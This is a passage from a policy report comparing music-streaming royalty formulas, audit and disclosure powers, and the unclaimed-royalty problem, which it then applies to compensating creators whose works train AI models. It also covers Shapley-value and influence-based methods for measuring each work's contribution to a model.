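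Even if the service pays out everything it collects, user-centric payment gives the star only 570, made up of 8.50 from each fan and 1.50 from everyone else. The star therefore leaves, and only 340 is available for the niche artist. Under pro rata, the star receives 593 for 59.3 percent of the plays, which is enough to stay. The niche artist then gets 407, which is more than 340 but less than the 430 that user-centric payment would have provided if the star had stayed.

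User-centric payment can also be the cheaper way to keep everyone. This happens when the artist whose fans listen less has a large enough majority of the subscribers, because that artist then has the most to gain from leaving. Alaei and colleagues therefore show that a formula should be judged by how it affects which artists stay, as well as by how it divides the current pool. They don't show that pro rata is generally better.

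The model gives artists a strong alternative to streaming, since a musician can sell directly to fans at close to the highest price they would pay. In the example, the service could keep only about 11 of the 1,000 it collects without losing the star. Spotify keeps about 30 percent of its revenue, which suggests that most real artists have much weaker alternatives. A superstar or a major label can threaten to leave more credibly than an artist ranked 20,000th, so the model supports pro rata mainly as a way to keep the stars.

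The simulations also assume that contracts stay the same. CNM notes that a new formula could lead artists and labels to renegotiate, so a 5 percent rise in the royalties on an artist's tracks would not necessarily raise the artist's income by 5 percent.

### What carries over to payments for AI

The choice between pro rata and user-centric payment matters only when users pay a flat fee. Alaei and colleagues prove that the two formulas give the same result if users pay for each use, because light users then no longer subsidise heavy ones. Similarly, CNM left free, advertising-funded listening out of its study because advertising income already rises and falls with use. AI developers sell both monthly subscriptions and metered access, which is charged by the amount of text or other material a customer's software processes. A pool funded only by metered charges would avoid the dispute between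 heavy and light users.

The dispute could be more severe for AI subscriptions than for music. A person can listen to only so many songs in a month, whereas a subscriber who runs automated software can generate thousands of outputs a day. Suppose that two subscribers each put 20 into a pool. One asks for 10 poems and the other generates 990 pieces of code. For simplicity, suppose also that the poems draw only on poets' work and the code only on programmers' work. Pro rata payment gives the poets 0.40 of the 40, and user-centric payment gives them 20. Real outputs draw on many kinds of work at once, so the division would be less clean, but somebody would still have to decide whether outputs or subscribers count equally.

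A one-off training fee involves no users, so the main argument in streaming doesn't apply to it, but the evidence on weights and thresholds does. AI pools may have far more claimants than music services, with most owed very little. A payment threshold would save significant costs, but it would also decide whether millions of people count as contributors at all. The Spotify case suggests applying the threshold to each person's total rather than to each work, and letting small balances accumulate from year to year. This would keep most of the savings while preserving small claims.

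Many AI proposals aim to favour a particular group, and rules that try to do this have a poor record. A legislature that wants authors and performers to receive more could give their works a higher weight in a formula, but the outcome would depend on data it doesn't have. It could instead reserve a fixed share of the pool for them, as Open Future proposes. This would guarantee the group the intended amount, though dividing the money within the group would still require a formula.

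Some of the theory fits AI badly. Homogeneity suits streams because they add up, but contributions to a model overlap. One way to handle overlap is to pay each contributor what the pool would lose without them, but Alaei and colleagues show that in a subscription service this can be less than an artist would earn alone. The subscription price depends on what the least keen subscribers will pay, so losing an artist whom only heavy listeners love may barely lower it, even though that artist could earn a lot by selling directly to fans.

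Data contributors also have less power to leave than streaming artists do, because a model that has already trained on a work keeps what it learned. Competition for artists puts some limit on how little a streaming formula can pay a star, but it would not do much for the makers of older works, so their protection would have to come from whoever governs the rule.

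## What outsiders could and could not check in streaming

Whatever formula a streaming service uses, contributors depend on the service to apply it properly. Labels, songwriters and public bodies in France, Britain and the United States have all tried to check whether services do so. Their experience suggests that four powers matter, and that an outsider can have one without the others: access to the data, the ability to recompute a payment, notice of a change before it takes effect, and recourse to someone who can order a correction.

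### A French study that depended on consent

The contradictory studies of user-centric payment that preceded CNM's were also hard to check. Sacem used Deezer's listening data, but it had only track totals that Deezer had already calculated and nothing about individual users, so it could not have redone the calculation. Deezer and Spotify withheld the full lists of parameters behind their own studies.

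Only Deezer ran CNM's common method itself, on data from about 2.5 million subscribers a month. Spotify ran its own narrower analysis, covering the top four distributors, French recordings, and the top-ranked artists and tracks. It also gave CNM a year of listening data from 100,000 subscribers with individual accounts, which let CNM apply parts of the common method to Spotify too. The results broadly agreed.

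When Deloitte recalculated a sample, its figures were identical to the platforms' at the most detailed level and similar when added up by artist or distributor. So an outsider who has the data can recompute a streaming payment. But recalculation checks only the arithmetic, not the data. Services usually remove streams they consider fraudulent before they calculate royalties. The data CNM analysed did not include those streams, so Deloitte could not judge whether the services had removed the right ones.

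No one could measure how much recommendations affect the division of revenue either. The industry has no common definition of a recommended play, and each platform keeps its methods confidential. CNM also wanted to test payment by listening time instead of by number of plays, but it did not receive the data before its deadline.

User-centric payment would make checking even harder. A label can verify a pro rata payment with three numbers: the pool, its own streams and everyone's streams. To verify a user-centric payment, it would need to know how much each subscriber who played its music paid into the pool and how much other music they played. Those records are personal, so a service could reasonably refuse to give them to a label. An independent auditor bound to secrecy could use them to check payments without disclosing them.

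Platforms also object to the cost of changing their systems. Spotify estimated that user-centric payment could raise its operating costs by 2 to 3 percent, while Deezer put its development work at 240 working days. CNM asked for a closer analysis because the estimates were so far apart. Only the platforms know what the change would cost, so this objection is hard for outsiders to check.

### From voluntary to compulsory access

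CNM could study only the services that agreed to take part. In their July report, *Rapport d'information sur le Centre national de la musique (CNM)*, the French senators Billon and Gosselin (2026) write that Amazon Music, Apple Music and YouTube refused to supply data for the 2021 study, even with full guarantees of confidentiality. Sacem complained to the senators that some companies systematically invoke trade secrets to resist a task that the law gave to a public body.

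Among the more cooperative services, Spotify says it answers every request from CNM in full and points to the royalty figures it publishes each year. Qobuz, a smaller French service, says it is the only one to have published its average payment per stream. Both say that preparing data for studies can take a lot of staff time, which is a fair complaint if several bodies ask for similar figures in different formats.

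Billon and Gosselin found that services sometimes set their own terms for supplying data, which prevents a proper comparison between them. Two French trade bodies for record labels told them that services generally give CNM only the 10,000 most-played tracks. Figures from the research firm Luminate, which cover all listening, show French music falling behind international artists outside the top ranks. A service can therefore influence the findings through its choice of which data to include, without falsifying anything. One of the trade bodies, UPFI, said its independent labels cannot verify how services actually divide the revenue.

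The senators' first recommendation is a law requiring streaming services to send data to CNM, which would supply the access that was missing in 2021. But CNM isn't a regulator, so if its analysts found that a service had underpaid a label, they could publish the finding but not order the service to pay.

The senators also want parliament to finish work on a bill, which the Senate passed unanimously, that would presume AI providers have used cultural works. The developer, which holds the training records, would have to prove that it did not use a work. The bill would not give owners access to those records.

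Britain instead relied on an agreed transparency code, written by an expert group that the government set up under its Intellectual Property Office. The code took effect on 31 July 2024 and is intended to build trust in licensing deals, usage data, audit rights and royalty payments. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, streaming services should give streaming data to the rightsholders who license music to them and explain how their services work. The code isn't legally binding, and the parties settle disputes themselves or with help from their trade bodies. Ignoring it breaches neither the law nor anyone's contract, according to Music Week. HITS Daily Double's *U.K. SETS STANDARD FOR MUSIC STREAMING* quotes the Council of Music Makers, which represents creators' organisations, as welcoming the code but calling its commitments "modest".

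The government planned a first review for early 2025 and a formal evaluation for 2026. No evaluation appears to have come out yet, so any effect on payments is undocumented. The code does give musicians an agreed standard to cite when they ask a label or service for information. If refused, they can complain to a trade body, but nobody can order the service to disclose its records.

### What American law lets an auditor do

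American songwriters have stronger formal powers. Congress created a single compulsory licence in 2018, and since 2021 streaming services have been able to use any song under it. The licence covers compositions but not recordings. The US Copyright Office designated a non-profit, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), to collect the money and pay songwriters and their publishers. Services must report to the MLC every month and certify their reports.

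*DSP Audits* describes the MLC's right to audit streaming services. An independent accountant with experience of music royalties may examine a service's books and data under confidentiality rules, and the service must answer reasonable requests. The services pay for audits through a separate charge that funds the MLC, so audits don't reduce royalties. This answers the objection that audits cost musicians more than they recover, and the confidentiality rules answer much of the objection about trade secrets.

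The MLC's audits can come late, because it can start an audit of a particular service only once in three calendar years and the law sets no deadline for finishing. On 10 January 2024 it gave notice to 49 services, including Spotify, Apple, Amazon and Google, of audits covering 2021 to 2023. The MLC's account of the audits names the services but gives no results. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Notice of Intent To Audit* (2026) made the newest audits public in February, and they concern three small companies. The services on the 2024 list can't receive another notice until 2027, so an auditor may have no right to examine an error from January 2024 until three years later. Until then the MLC has the monthly reports and can ask questions about them.

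The MLC can also take away a service's licence. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists 11 services, including the radio company iHeartMedia, that received default notices, mostly for missing payments, and then corrected the problem. Two others, Napster and Music Health, lost their licences. The threat works well when a service has plainly failed to pay, but it is poorly suited to disputes about how to calculate the payment.

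### The audiobook bundle

The MLC's main dispute is of that kind. In November 2023 Spotify added 15 hours of audiobooks a month to its Premium subscriptions without raising the price, and it kept reporting Premium to the MLC as a music service. In March 2024 it launched a separate $9.99 plan, Audiobooks Access, and began to report Premium as a bundle of music and audiobooks. American rules let a service divide a bundle's revenue in proportion to the separate price of each part. Spotify priced the music at $10.99 and the audiobooks at $9.99, so the share of individual Premium revenue that counted as music fell from 100 percent to 52.4 percent (10.99 / 20.98). These figures come from the MLC's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), which presents one side's allegations.

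The effect on songwriters depends on a formula with four steps:

1. The service takes a percentage of its music revenue, 15.2 percent in 2024, and compares it with a percentage of what it pays for recordings. It keeps the larger amount. For an ordinary music subscription, the second amount can't exceed $1.10 per subscriber.
2. It subtracts the performance royalties that it pays to songwriters and publishers separately.
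3. It compares the result with a minimum of 60 cents per subscriber for an ordinary music subscription, or 33 cents for a bundle, and again keeps the larger amount.
4. It divides this pool among songs by number of plays.

Suppose that a subscriber pays $10.99, of which the service spends an invented $5.50 on recordings and $0.65 on performance royalties. If the plan is classified as a music subscription, the service owes 15.2 percent of $10.99, or $1.67, which leaves $1.02 for songwriters after performance royalties. If the plan is classified as a bundle, its music revenue is only $5.76, and 15.2 percent of that is $0.88. The service then owes 24.5 percent of its recording costs instead, because that amount, $1.35, is larger. This leaves $0.70 after performance royalties. The pool for songwriters shrinks by almost a third, although subscribers have paid the same and played the same songs.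 The loss is smaller than the fall in music revenue because the payment based on recording costs limits it.

The MLC sued in May 2024. Hypebot's *MLC Spotify lawsuit dismissed, bundled royalties unchanged* (2025) reports that Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the case in January 2025, accepting that Premium is a bundle because audiobooks differ from music and have "more than token value". In September 2025 she let the MLC try again with the argument that, even if Premium is a bundle, $9.99 is the wrong price for the audiobooks. That is the price of Audiobooks Access, which also includes music, so it isn't the price of audiobooks alone. Premium subscribers at first received the same 15 hours at no extra charge, and the price of the individual plan later rose by only a dollar. If a dollar were the right value for the audiobooks, about 92 percent of the revenue would count as music.

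According to Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling*, Judge Torres refused on 1 September 2026 to let the MLC appeal the bundle decision before the case is over. She also struck out Spotify's defence that the MLC had unfairly singled it out, because the law does not require the MLC to pursue every service in the same way at the same time. The price of the audiobooks remains undecided.

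Spotify maintains that it follows the letter of the law, and the court has so far agreed with it on the classification. The MLC had the reports, knew the formula and could go to court. But even in one of the most closely supervised payment systems in music, it had no power to stop the change while someone examined it. Spotify began paying under its own reading of the rules, and the MLC had to sue to recover the difference. More than two and a half years later, nobody has ruled on the correct amount. Advance notice and a quick decision by a neutral official would have helped songwriters more than another audit.

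The same argument would arise over an AI levy wherever a company sells a model as part of a larger product. If a developer could set the separate price of each part of a package, it could largely decide how much of its revenue counts toward the contributors' pool. Outsiders could not detect the problem by checking the formula for dividing the pool or the records of what a model trained on.

### Promotion inside recommendations

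Even with complete and accurate play counts, outsiders could not tell why people played a song. Spotify's Discovery Mode lets labels make their songs more visible in exchange for a lower royalty. Suppose a pool of $10 covers 1,000 plays, 100 of them for one label. The label accepts a 30 percent discount, and its plays rise to 160 while total listening stays the same. It now earns $1.12 instead of $1. Everyone else's income falls from $9 to $8.40, and the service gains $0.48 if it keeps the discount. If every label accepted the same terms, none would gain visibility over the others and all would earn 30 percent less.

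The other artists in this example can see from their statements that they had fewer plays, but not whether listeners lost interest or the service steered them to other music. An auditor who checked every payment against the play counts would find no error.

In November 2025 a subscriber, Genevieve Capolongo, sued Spotify in New York, alleging that it presents paid promotion as personal recommendation. Spotify called the claims "nonsense" (Music Business Worldwide, *Spotify calls ‘payola’ lawsuit ‘nonsense’ as class action targets playlist practices*). It told AllHipHop that Discovery Mode is transparent and that independent musicians widely use it (*Spotify Denies Payola Allegations In New Class Action*). Whether these musicians benefit from Discovery Mode depends partly on how many others use it, which only Spotify can observe.

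No court has examined the allegation. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit* reports that on 30 April 2026 Judge John Koeltl sent Capolongo to private arbitration, as Spotify's terms of use require, and dismissed the class claims. Capolongo wanted the court to make Spotify disclose when commercial considerations influence its recommendations. She also objected that arbitration offers too little discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents. The judge found no sign that the procedure would deny her a fair chance to present her case, Legal Newsline reports. But her own claim was worth between $5 and $21, and few people would pay an expert to study a recommendation system over a claim that small. The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design* argues that the court approved a dispute system that Spotify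 had designed for challenges to its own conduct.

Such an agreement does not stop a public authority from demanding documents. On 22 April 2026 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, sent civil investigative demands, which are formal orders to supply information, to Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas AG accuses music platforms of accepting bribes to promote artists* reports that the investigation concerns undisclosed payments for playlist placement or higher rankings. The law firm Benesch notes that the authorities may not need to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone. The investigation does not itself establish wrongdoing, and it rests on consumer protection law. Even if it succeeds, it may do more to inform listeners than to compensate artists who lost plays.

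Outsiders lack the power to inspect the recommendation system's records, in particular which songs received a boost and on what terms. The French senators recommend that CNM work with platforms on the transparency of their algorithms, but they don't propose making this compulsory, as they do for royalty data. A company could probably disclose that a song received paid promotion without revealing how its algorithm works, so the trade-secret objection is weaker for the terms of a boost than for the code.

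### Royalties with no one to pay

Even when the calculation is right, the money may not reach the people it is owed to. Services identify recordings, but songwriters own compositions, so someone has to connect the two. The UK's Intellectual Property Office says that incomplete or inaccurate metadata, the information attached to a recording about who made it, can delay payment considerably or prevent it. The Office commissioned *Music Streaming Metadata Mapping Report* (Collopy, 2026) to gather evidence from the industry, and a technical group is working on indicators to measure the problem.

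In the United States, streaming services reported about $3.5 billion in song royalties to the MLC for 2021 to 2024. When the MLC first processed them, it couldn't pay out $737 million, or 21 percent. By March 2026 it had reduced this to $477 million by reprocessing the data as members registered more songs. Of the $477 million, $253 million was for recordings that the MLC had not linked to a registered song, $204 million was for songs it had identified but whose shares nobody had fully claimed, and $20 million was on hold.

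Before 2021, streaming services kept the royalties they couldn't match to owners, and outsiders had little idea how much there was. Under the new law, 21 services transferred to the MLC the unmatched royalties they still held from 2007 to 2020, which came to $397 million after adjustments. By June 2026 the MLC had paid out $237 million, or 60 percent. Moving the money to a body whose job is to find the owners helped. Publishing the data also helped, because anyone can search the MLC's records and independent distributors can look for their customers' unmatched recordings. In 2025 the MLC also enrolled more than 220 people for whom it was already holding royalties and paid them nearly $4 million. It spent $43.9 million that year, about 5 percent of the royalties it processed. The services pay this cost on top of royalties, as their trade body, the Digital Media Association, points out.

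The law requires the MLC to distribute whatever remains unclaimed according to market share, and the MLC intends to start in 2027. If $200 million were left, a publisher with a quarter of the market would receive about $50 million. Each dollar the MLC matched to a missing songwriter before then would cost that publisher 25 cents. In June 2026 publishers held ten of the fourteen voting seats on the MLC's board, one of them subject to appointment, and songwriters held four. Some of the people who decide how hard to search for missing songwriters would therefore gain if the search failed. However, the committee that oversees unclaimed royalties has equal numbers of publishers and songwriters, and the rising match rate does not suggest that the board is holding back the search. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) reviewed the MLC and renewed its designation in June.

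Missing songwriters can't dispute payments they don't know exist, so a right of appeal doesn't help them until someone finds them. An AI pool would have this problem on a larger scale because so many of its contributors don't belong to a collecting society. If the rule also gave unclaimed money to registered contributors, the owners of the largest catalogues would be paid for works they didn't make.

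## Whether a work's contribution to a model can be measured well enough to pay on

AI training produces nothing like a count of streams, so researchers define a work's contribution as how much worse the model would be without it, or how much less likely the model would be to generate a particular song. A developer can measure this by retraining the model without the work, but retraining is expensive, and the result depends on which other works stay in the training data.

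### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Suppose a developer trains a song generator on three catalogues, A, B and C. A and B are near-duplicates, such as two collections of very similar dance tracks. A model trained on either or both of them is worth 60. C contains different music and adds 40 to any model, so a model trained on all three is worth 100.

The simplest method, leave-one-out, compares the full model with one trained on everything except a single catalogue. Suppose a model trained on catalogues A, B and C is worth 100, and A and B supply the same thing. Removing only A or only B leaves the model worth 100, so each scores 0, while C scores 40. The scores leave 60 of the 100 unassigned. If the developer scaled them up to pay out the whole sum, C would receive all of it, although a model trained on C alone is worth less than one trained on A alone.

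The Shapley value looks at every group that a catalogue could have joined. For catalogue i, it is

φ_i = (1/n) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / m(S)

Here n is the number of catalogues, v(S) is the value of a model trained on the group S, and m(S) is the number of groups of the same size as S that leave out i. The sum runs over every group without i, including the empty one. The formula averages what i adds to groups of each size, then averages the results across sizes.

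Catalogue A adds 60 on its own. When added to one other catalogue, it adds 0 to B and 60 to C, an average of 30. It adds 0 to B and C together. The average of 60, 30 and 0 is 30, so A receives 30, and so does B. C adds 40 in every case, so it receives 40, and the payments total 100.

Most people would probably find this fairer than leave-one-out, but it is also a convention. If B did not exist, A's owner would receive 60. B therefore costs A's owner 30 without improving the model, and the formula does not account for which work came first. Protecting originals from imitations would require a separate rule.

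### From a formula to a royalty

The idea of paying AI royalties by Shapley value goes back to Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*. In their scheme, a user pays for a generated picture. The value of a group of owners S, written v(S), measures on a logarithmic scale how much more likely a model trained on their works would have been to produce that picture than a model trained only on public-domain material. Each owner's share of the royalty is their Shapley value divided by the total for all owners, with negative values set to zero.

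Researchers tested a scheme for dividing revenue on the work of four famous painters. They took an image model that had not trained on any of the four, fine-tuned it on different combinations of their paintings, and calculated each painter's share. The largest share generally went to the painter whose style the picture resembled, and when a picture mixed the styles of Van Gogh and Monet, both received credit. The researchers then repeated the test with four companies' logos. When they asked for logos of Coca-Cola and DHL, which were not among the four, each of the four companies received a nearly equal share.

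Wang and colleagues take the equal shares as a sign that the method treats nobody disproportionately. But the shares always add up to one, so the four companies would split the entire royalty even for a logo to which they had contributed very little. A workable rule would also have to reduce the royalty when the owners' combined contribution is small.

The scheme also becomes expensive quickly, because each additional owner doubles the number of combinations. Four owners require 15 models besides the starting one, 22 owners require about 4.2 million, and 100 owners require more than 10^30. Leave-one-out needs only one extra model per owner, but even that is impractical when millions of works must be valued separately. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025), which argues for paying the people who produced the data, accepts that valuing every item in a large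 dataset is generally intractable.

Sampling reduces the computation needed to estimate each owner's share. A developer can add the owners' data one at a time in a random order, record how the model changes after each step, and repeat this with a few other orders. It can also calculate shares for a small fraction of outputs and apply them to the rest. Farchy and Blain report that sampling gives accurate results but is still too slow for large datasets. Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a handful of owners, each with enough data to affect the model. They warn that a small owner's share would be insignificant, and also noisy because chance in training makes two runs on the same data produce slightly different models.

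### Estimating influence without retraining

Most later researchers have looked for estimates that need less computation. They usually start with the gradient, a list of how each of the model's parameters would have to change to make a given item more likely. If a training song and a generated song have similar gradients, training on the first probably made the second more likely.

Influence functions estimate how the finished model would have changed if a training item had counted slightly more, and how that change would have affected the output. The calculation needs a table of how every pair of parameters interacts. For a fairly small music model with 400 million parameters, that table would have 160 quadrillion entries, so practical methods use a compressed approximation.

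TRAK, another widely used method, uses random projection to shrink each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers. It then approximates the model with a far simpler one, in which the effect of removing an item is easy to calculate. Farchy and Blain describe a test on a fairly small music dataset in which TRAK's estimates correlated only about 30 percent with the results of training on subsets of the data.

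Other methods work during training. A model learns in many small steps, each from a small batch of data. After each step, In-Run Data Shapley credits the items in the batch according to how much the model's predictions on separate test data improved. This adds little computing time, but the developer has to do it while the model trains. The method estimates how much an item contributed to the model's general performance, not to a particular generated song, so it suits dividing an annual pool better than paying a royalty on each output. Farchy and Blain wrote in 2025 that nobody had validated it at large scale.

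Developers can also pay the owners of the works that most resemble an output, without measuring which works influenced it. This is cheap to run and easy to explain to a musician. But Farchy and Blain point out that, for images, this method credits many works that did not contribute and can reduce the credit given to one that did.

### A test against retraining

An estimate can be useful for research without being good enough to pay on. Zhang and colleagues checked several estimation methods for music against the results of retraining. They fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, an openly available audio model, on 475 tracks by 22 artists, and then trained 22 more versions, each without one artist's catalogue. For 200 generated clips, they recorded how much worse each version was at reproducing the clip. The model did worse without the catalogue in 97.6 percent of the 4,400 combinations of artist and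 clip, as one would expect if catalogues contribute something.

They compared these results with estimates from EKFAC, an influence-function method, and D-TRAK, a relative of TRAK. They ran a second experiment using LoGra and TRAK with a model that generates notes instead of audio. It used 500 outputs, along with melodies and harmonies from 100 artists.

The two audio methods were about equally poor at ranking the artists behind each clip. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the retraining results and 0 is no relationship, EKFAC scored 0.050 and D-TRAK 0.054. Their correlations with the size of the contributions were higher, at 0.188 and 0.177.

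The methods would lead to very different payments. For the typical artist, EKFAC's scores changed by about 8,000 units for each unit of true contribution, against about 5 for D-TRAK. In the experiment with notes, the methods' scales differed by a factor of about ten trillion. The scaling error also differs from artist to artist, which distorts each artist's share of a fixed pool. If it were the same for every artist, it would cancel out when the developer calculated shares. If two catalogues contribute equally and the method inflates one twice as much as the other, the first receives two-thirds of the money.

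For six of the 22 artists under EKFAC and three under D-TRAK, the score tended to fall as the true contribution rose. One of the six had 31 classical tracks, the most stylistically consistent catalogue. A 31-track classical catalogue was also the only one that D-TRAK measured well enough for a royalty to make sense, and only if the artist didn't mind risk much. An artist's income could therefore depend on which method the developer chose.

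### When a royalty is better than a fixed fee

Zhang and colleagues turn these errors into a payment rule through informativeness, which they define as

I = Cov(â, a*) / Var(â)

where a* is the true contribution and â is the measured score. It is the slope of a line through the data, showing how much the true contribution rises on average when the score rises by one unit. With simple random error, it is 0 if the score carries no information and 1 if the score is perfect.

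The rule sets the royalty rate ρ by balancing two effects. A higher rate makes a creator's pay follow the true contribution more closely, which adds ρ × Cov(v, a*π) to the objective, where π is revenue, a* is the creator's true share of it, and v is the revenue that the method credits to the creator. A higher rate also makes the creator's income more volatile, which subtracts (α/2) × ρ² × Var(v), where α measures how much the creator dislikes risk. The best rate is I / α, limited to the range 0 to 1, where I = Cov(v, a*π) / Var(v).

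The typical artist in the audio experiment had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.05, so true contributions varied only a twentieth as much as the errors. Informativeness is therefore 0.05 / 1.05, or about 0.048. With α at 2, the royalty rate is 2.4 percent, compared with 50 percent if measurement were perfect. If an artist's measured contribution is $10,000 higher than usual in some month, the artist's pay rises by about $240, instead of the $5,000 it would rise with perfect measurement. The fixed fee makes up nearly all the rest of the payment.

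At that level of risk aversion, the audio experiment did not measure any artist's contribution precisely enough for a contract based mainly on royalties, and the results for notes were similar. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the signal-to-noise ratio would have to be 25 to 40 times higher to close half of the gap to perfect measurement. That would bring the typical artist's ratio to about 1 and the royalty rate to 25 percent.

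The formula applies only if someone, such as a regulator or a collecting society, wants pay to follow contribution for its own sake. A platform that cares only about profit would pay a fixed fee even if it could measure contributions perfectly. In the model, that fee varies with what each creator could earn without licensing to the platform, so it favours creators with good alternatives. The research gives a reason to avoid royalties on individual outputs for now, but it doesn't provide a fair way to set the fees.

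The experiments have limits too. They measured each artist's true contribution by training one model without that artist's work, so some of the apparent error may be chance variation in the retraining. The catalogues were also small, and the effects of removing larger ones generally varied more, which makes them easier to detect. More fundamentally, this measure of true contribution is itself leave-one-out, so in the example of the three catalogues, even a perfect estimate would give A and B nothing.

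Measurement may also improve slowly if it depends on competition between platforms. In the economic model, platforms compete for exclusive licences to whole catalogues, and the platform that measures a catalogue most accurately wins it. A lagging platform gains nothing from improving until it overtakes the leader, even though its improvement would force the leader to offer creators more. This is a reason for collecting societies or public bodies to help pay for measurement research.

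### Recordings that seem to influence everything

Even an accurate attribution score can combine several kinds of influence. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four music models on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks. Each model generated 480 pieces, and the team scored every segment against every piece with six attribution methods, some in several versions.

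Earlier research had found that a few training items appear among the most influential for almost any output. If a developer paid royalties on such scores, the owners of those items would receive part of every payment, whether the user had asked for folk or heavy metal. Han and colleagues therefore divided each score into three parts:

- **Global:** the segment's average score over all the generated pieces.
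- **Group:** what the segment adds, on average, for a cluster of pieces with similar patterns of scores.
- **Specific:** what remains for the single piece.

The global part accounted for 1.4 to 65 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the model and the method, compared with 0.2 percent expected by chance. It was smallest in TRAK's scores and largest in those of TracIn, which adds up gradient comparisons from several stages of training. The choice of method would therefore strongly affect how much of a royalty went to the same recordings every time, though these percentages are not themselves shares of the money.

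The global part reflects a real dependence on certain recordings, so it isn't simply an error that developers should remove. Han and colleagues deleted the 3,000 segments with the highest global scores, a tenth of the data, and retrained the models. Across the generated pieces, the models then did worse than after the deletion of 3,000 random segments. Han and colleagues think this kind of influence suits a general payment for training better than a royalty on one song. That seems right, since the owner's contribution is the same whatever the user asks for.

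The other two parts are harder to turn into payments. The clusters in the scores hardly matched musical genres, and the team could not tell what they represent, so a developer could not explain to a jazz musician why a given cluster led to a payment. The specific part depends on how the analyst forms the groups. When Han and colleagues switched from genres to clusters, about half of the 50 most influential segments for a typical piece changed under three of the methods, and between a fifth and roughly a third changed under the others. So even the ranking behind a royalty on a single song would depend on a technical choice that few musicians would know about.

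Still, the deletion tests show that attribution can find large sets of recordings that matter more to a model than random sets do. Payment would also require the scores to measure how much more they matter, which the tests don't show.

### General-purpose models

All these experiments involved specialised models, or models fine-tuned on known catalogues. Farchy and Blain conclude that the causal and similarity methods do not work for general-purpose models. A single dataset rarely has a decisive influence on such a model, so precise measurement may cost more than the extra money a catalogue's owner could expect from it. If calculating the royalty on an answer costs as much as the profit from that answer, no money is left to divide. Farchy and Blain would still use the methods to divide money among creators when a specialised model draws on a limited number of known catalogues.

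The legal scholar Matthew Sag notes that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) on which Meta trained its Llama 3 model. A century of the newspaper would therefore supply about 0.03 percent of the training data. Its influence could be greater, because good journalism may improve a model more per word than most web pages do, but leaving out those articles would still make a small difference that is hard to distinguish from chance.

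Computing power may not remain the main obstacle, since researchers have already applied influence methods to large language models. Checking the results is harder. Zhang and colleagues judged their estimates by training 22 more versions of the model. Nobody is likely to retrain a leading general-purpose model once for each newspaper, with that newspaper left out, so a publisher who doubted its score would have no reliable result to compare it with.

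Sag argues that a collective licence for language models could not tie pay to use, because no technology can reliably trace which works influenced an output. In Sag's view, the licence would work like a tax and would mainly pay large rightsholders who already have deals. The point about tracing is strong, but collective licences have never required perfect tracing. In France, the body that collects payments for recorded music played in discotheques uses a sample of 120 venues to decide how to divide the money. That sample records real plays, however, and an AI licence would need some other substitute for measured use.

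### Valuing groups of data

One possible substitute is to value kinds of data instead of individual works. Weyl and Castro Fernandez argue in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need* that developers already produce the necessary information whenever they train a model. The data mixture, the proportions in which a developer combines sources such as news, code and social media comments, would show how to divide the money among those sources. Scaling laws, the measured relationship between the amount of data and computing power and a model's performance, would show how much of the model's value comes from data.

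Suppose that news makes up 2 percent of the text a developer collects but 8 percent of the text it uses in training, because the developer repeats it or discards much of the rest. Comments make up 60 percent of what it collects and 12 percent of what it uses. If a revenue pool of 100 is divided according to each source's share of the training text, news receives 8 and comments receive 12, so news earns 20 times as much per word collected.

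This approach is attractive because it uses decisions the developer makes for its own reasons. Unlike an influence score, the mixture also exists before anyone generates an output, and one calculation could cover a year's payments. But the approach assumes that a developer uses more of a source because the source is more valuable, and research on mixtures gives several reasons to doubt this.

Developers may not know the best mixture of data sources. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a comparison in which no method for choosing proportions consistently beat weighting every source equally, reportedly because the formulas ignore how sources affect one another. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, likewise stress that combining datasets from different fields has effects that none of them has alone. If so, the value of a news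 archive depends on what else is in the mixture. The Shapley value tries to solve the same problem of overlap for individual catalogues.

Developers can also choose the proportions of their training data for reasons other than rewarding quality. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) refers to a theoretical result that training on proportions different from those of the intended task almost always improves performance. A developer might therefore use more of a source than its importance to users would suggest. If payments depended on the mixture, the developer might also change it to reduce what it owes.

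*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes scaling laws that express a model's error as a function of the amount of data, the size of the model and the mixture of data sources. In one version, the mixture changes only the lowest error the model could reach. In another, it also changes how much the model gains from more data or more parameters. If the second version is correct, a source's value changes with the size of the model, and the developer would have to estimate the shares again for each new model.

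Some evidence from small models is encouraging. *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024) estimated an item's value from how quickly its contribution shrinks as the dataset grows. The estimates agreed with those from slower sampling methods on four datasets. But the models were logistic regressions, which are far simpler than language models. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) still lists estimating data's contribution to production as an open problem.

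Experiments would give better evidence of what data contributes to a model than the proportions in its training mixture. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* describes a method that trains small models on different mixtures and uses the results to predict the performance of a large one. The method aims to use about 2 percent of the computing power of the full training run. A developer could use it to estimate how much worse its model would be with less journalism or less code. The predictions may not be perfect, but independent researchers could at least repeat the experiment if they had the data.

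The mixture and such experiments, like the rough estimates that RadicalxChange favours, divide money only between kinds of data. A local newspaper's share of the journalism money would still depend on some other rule.

### Which payments measurement can support

Measured payment works best for a specialised model trained on a few large catalogues. With five record companies, the developer would need to fine-tune 31 versions of a song generator, one for each combination of their catalogues, or 93 if it trained each version three times to average out chance. It could then calculate Shapley values from real results instead of estimates and use them as shares of the pool for the next year, which avoids measuring contributions to each song that users generate.

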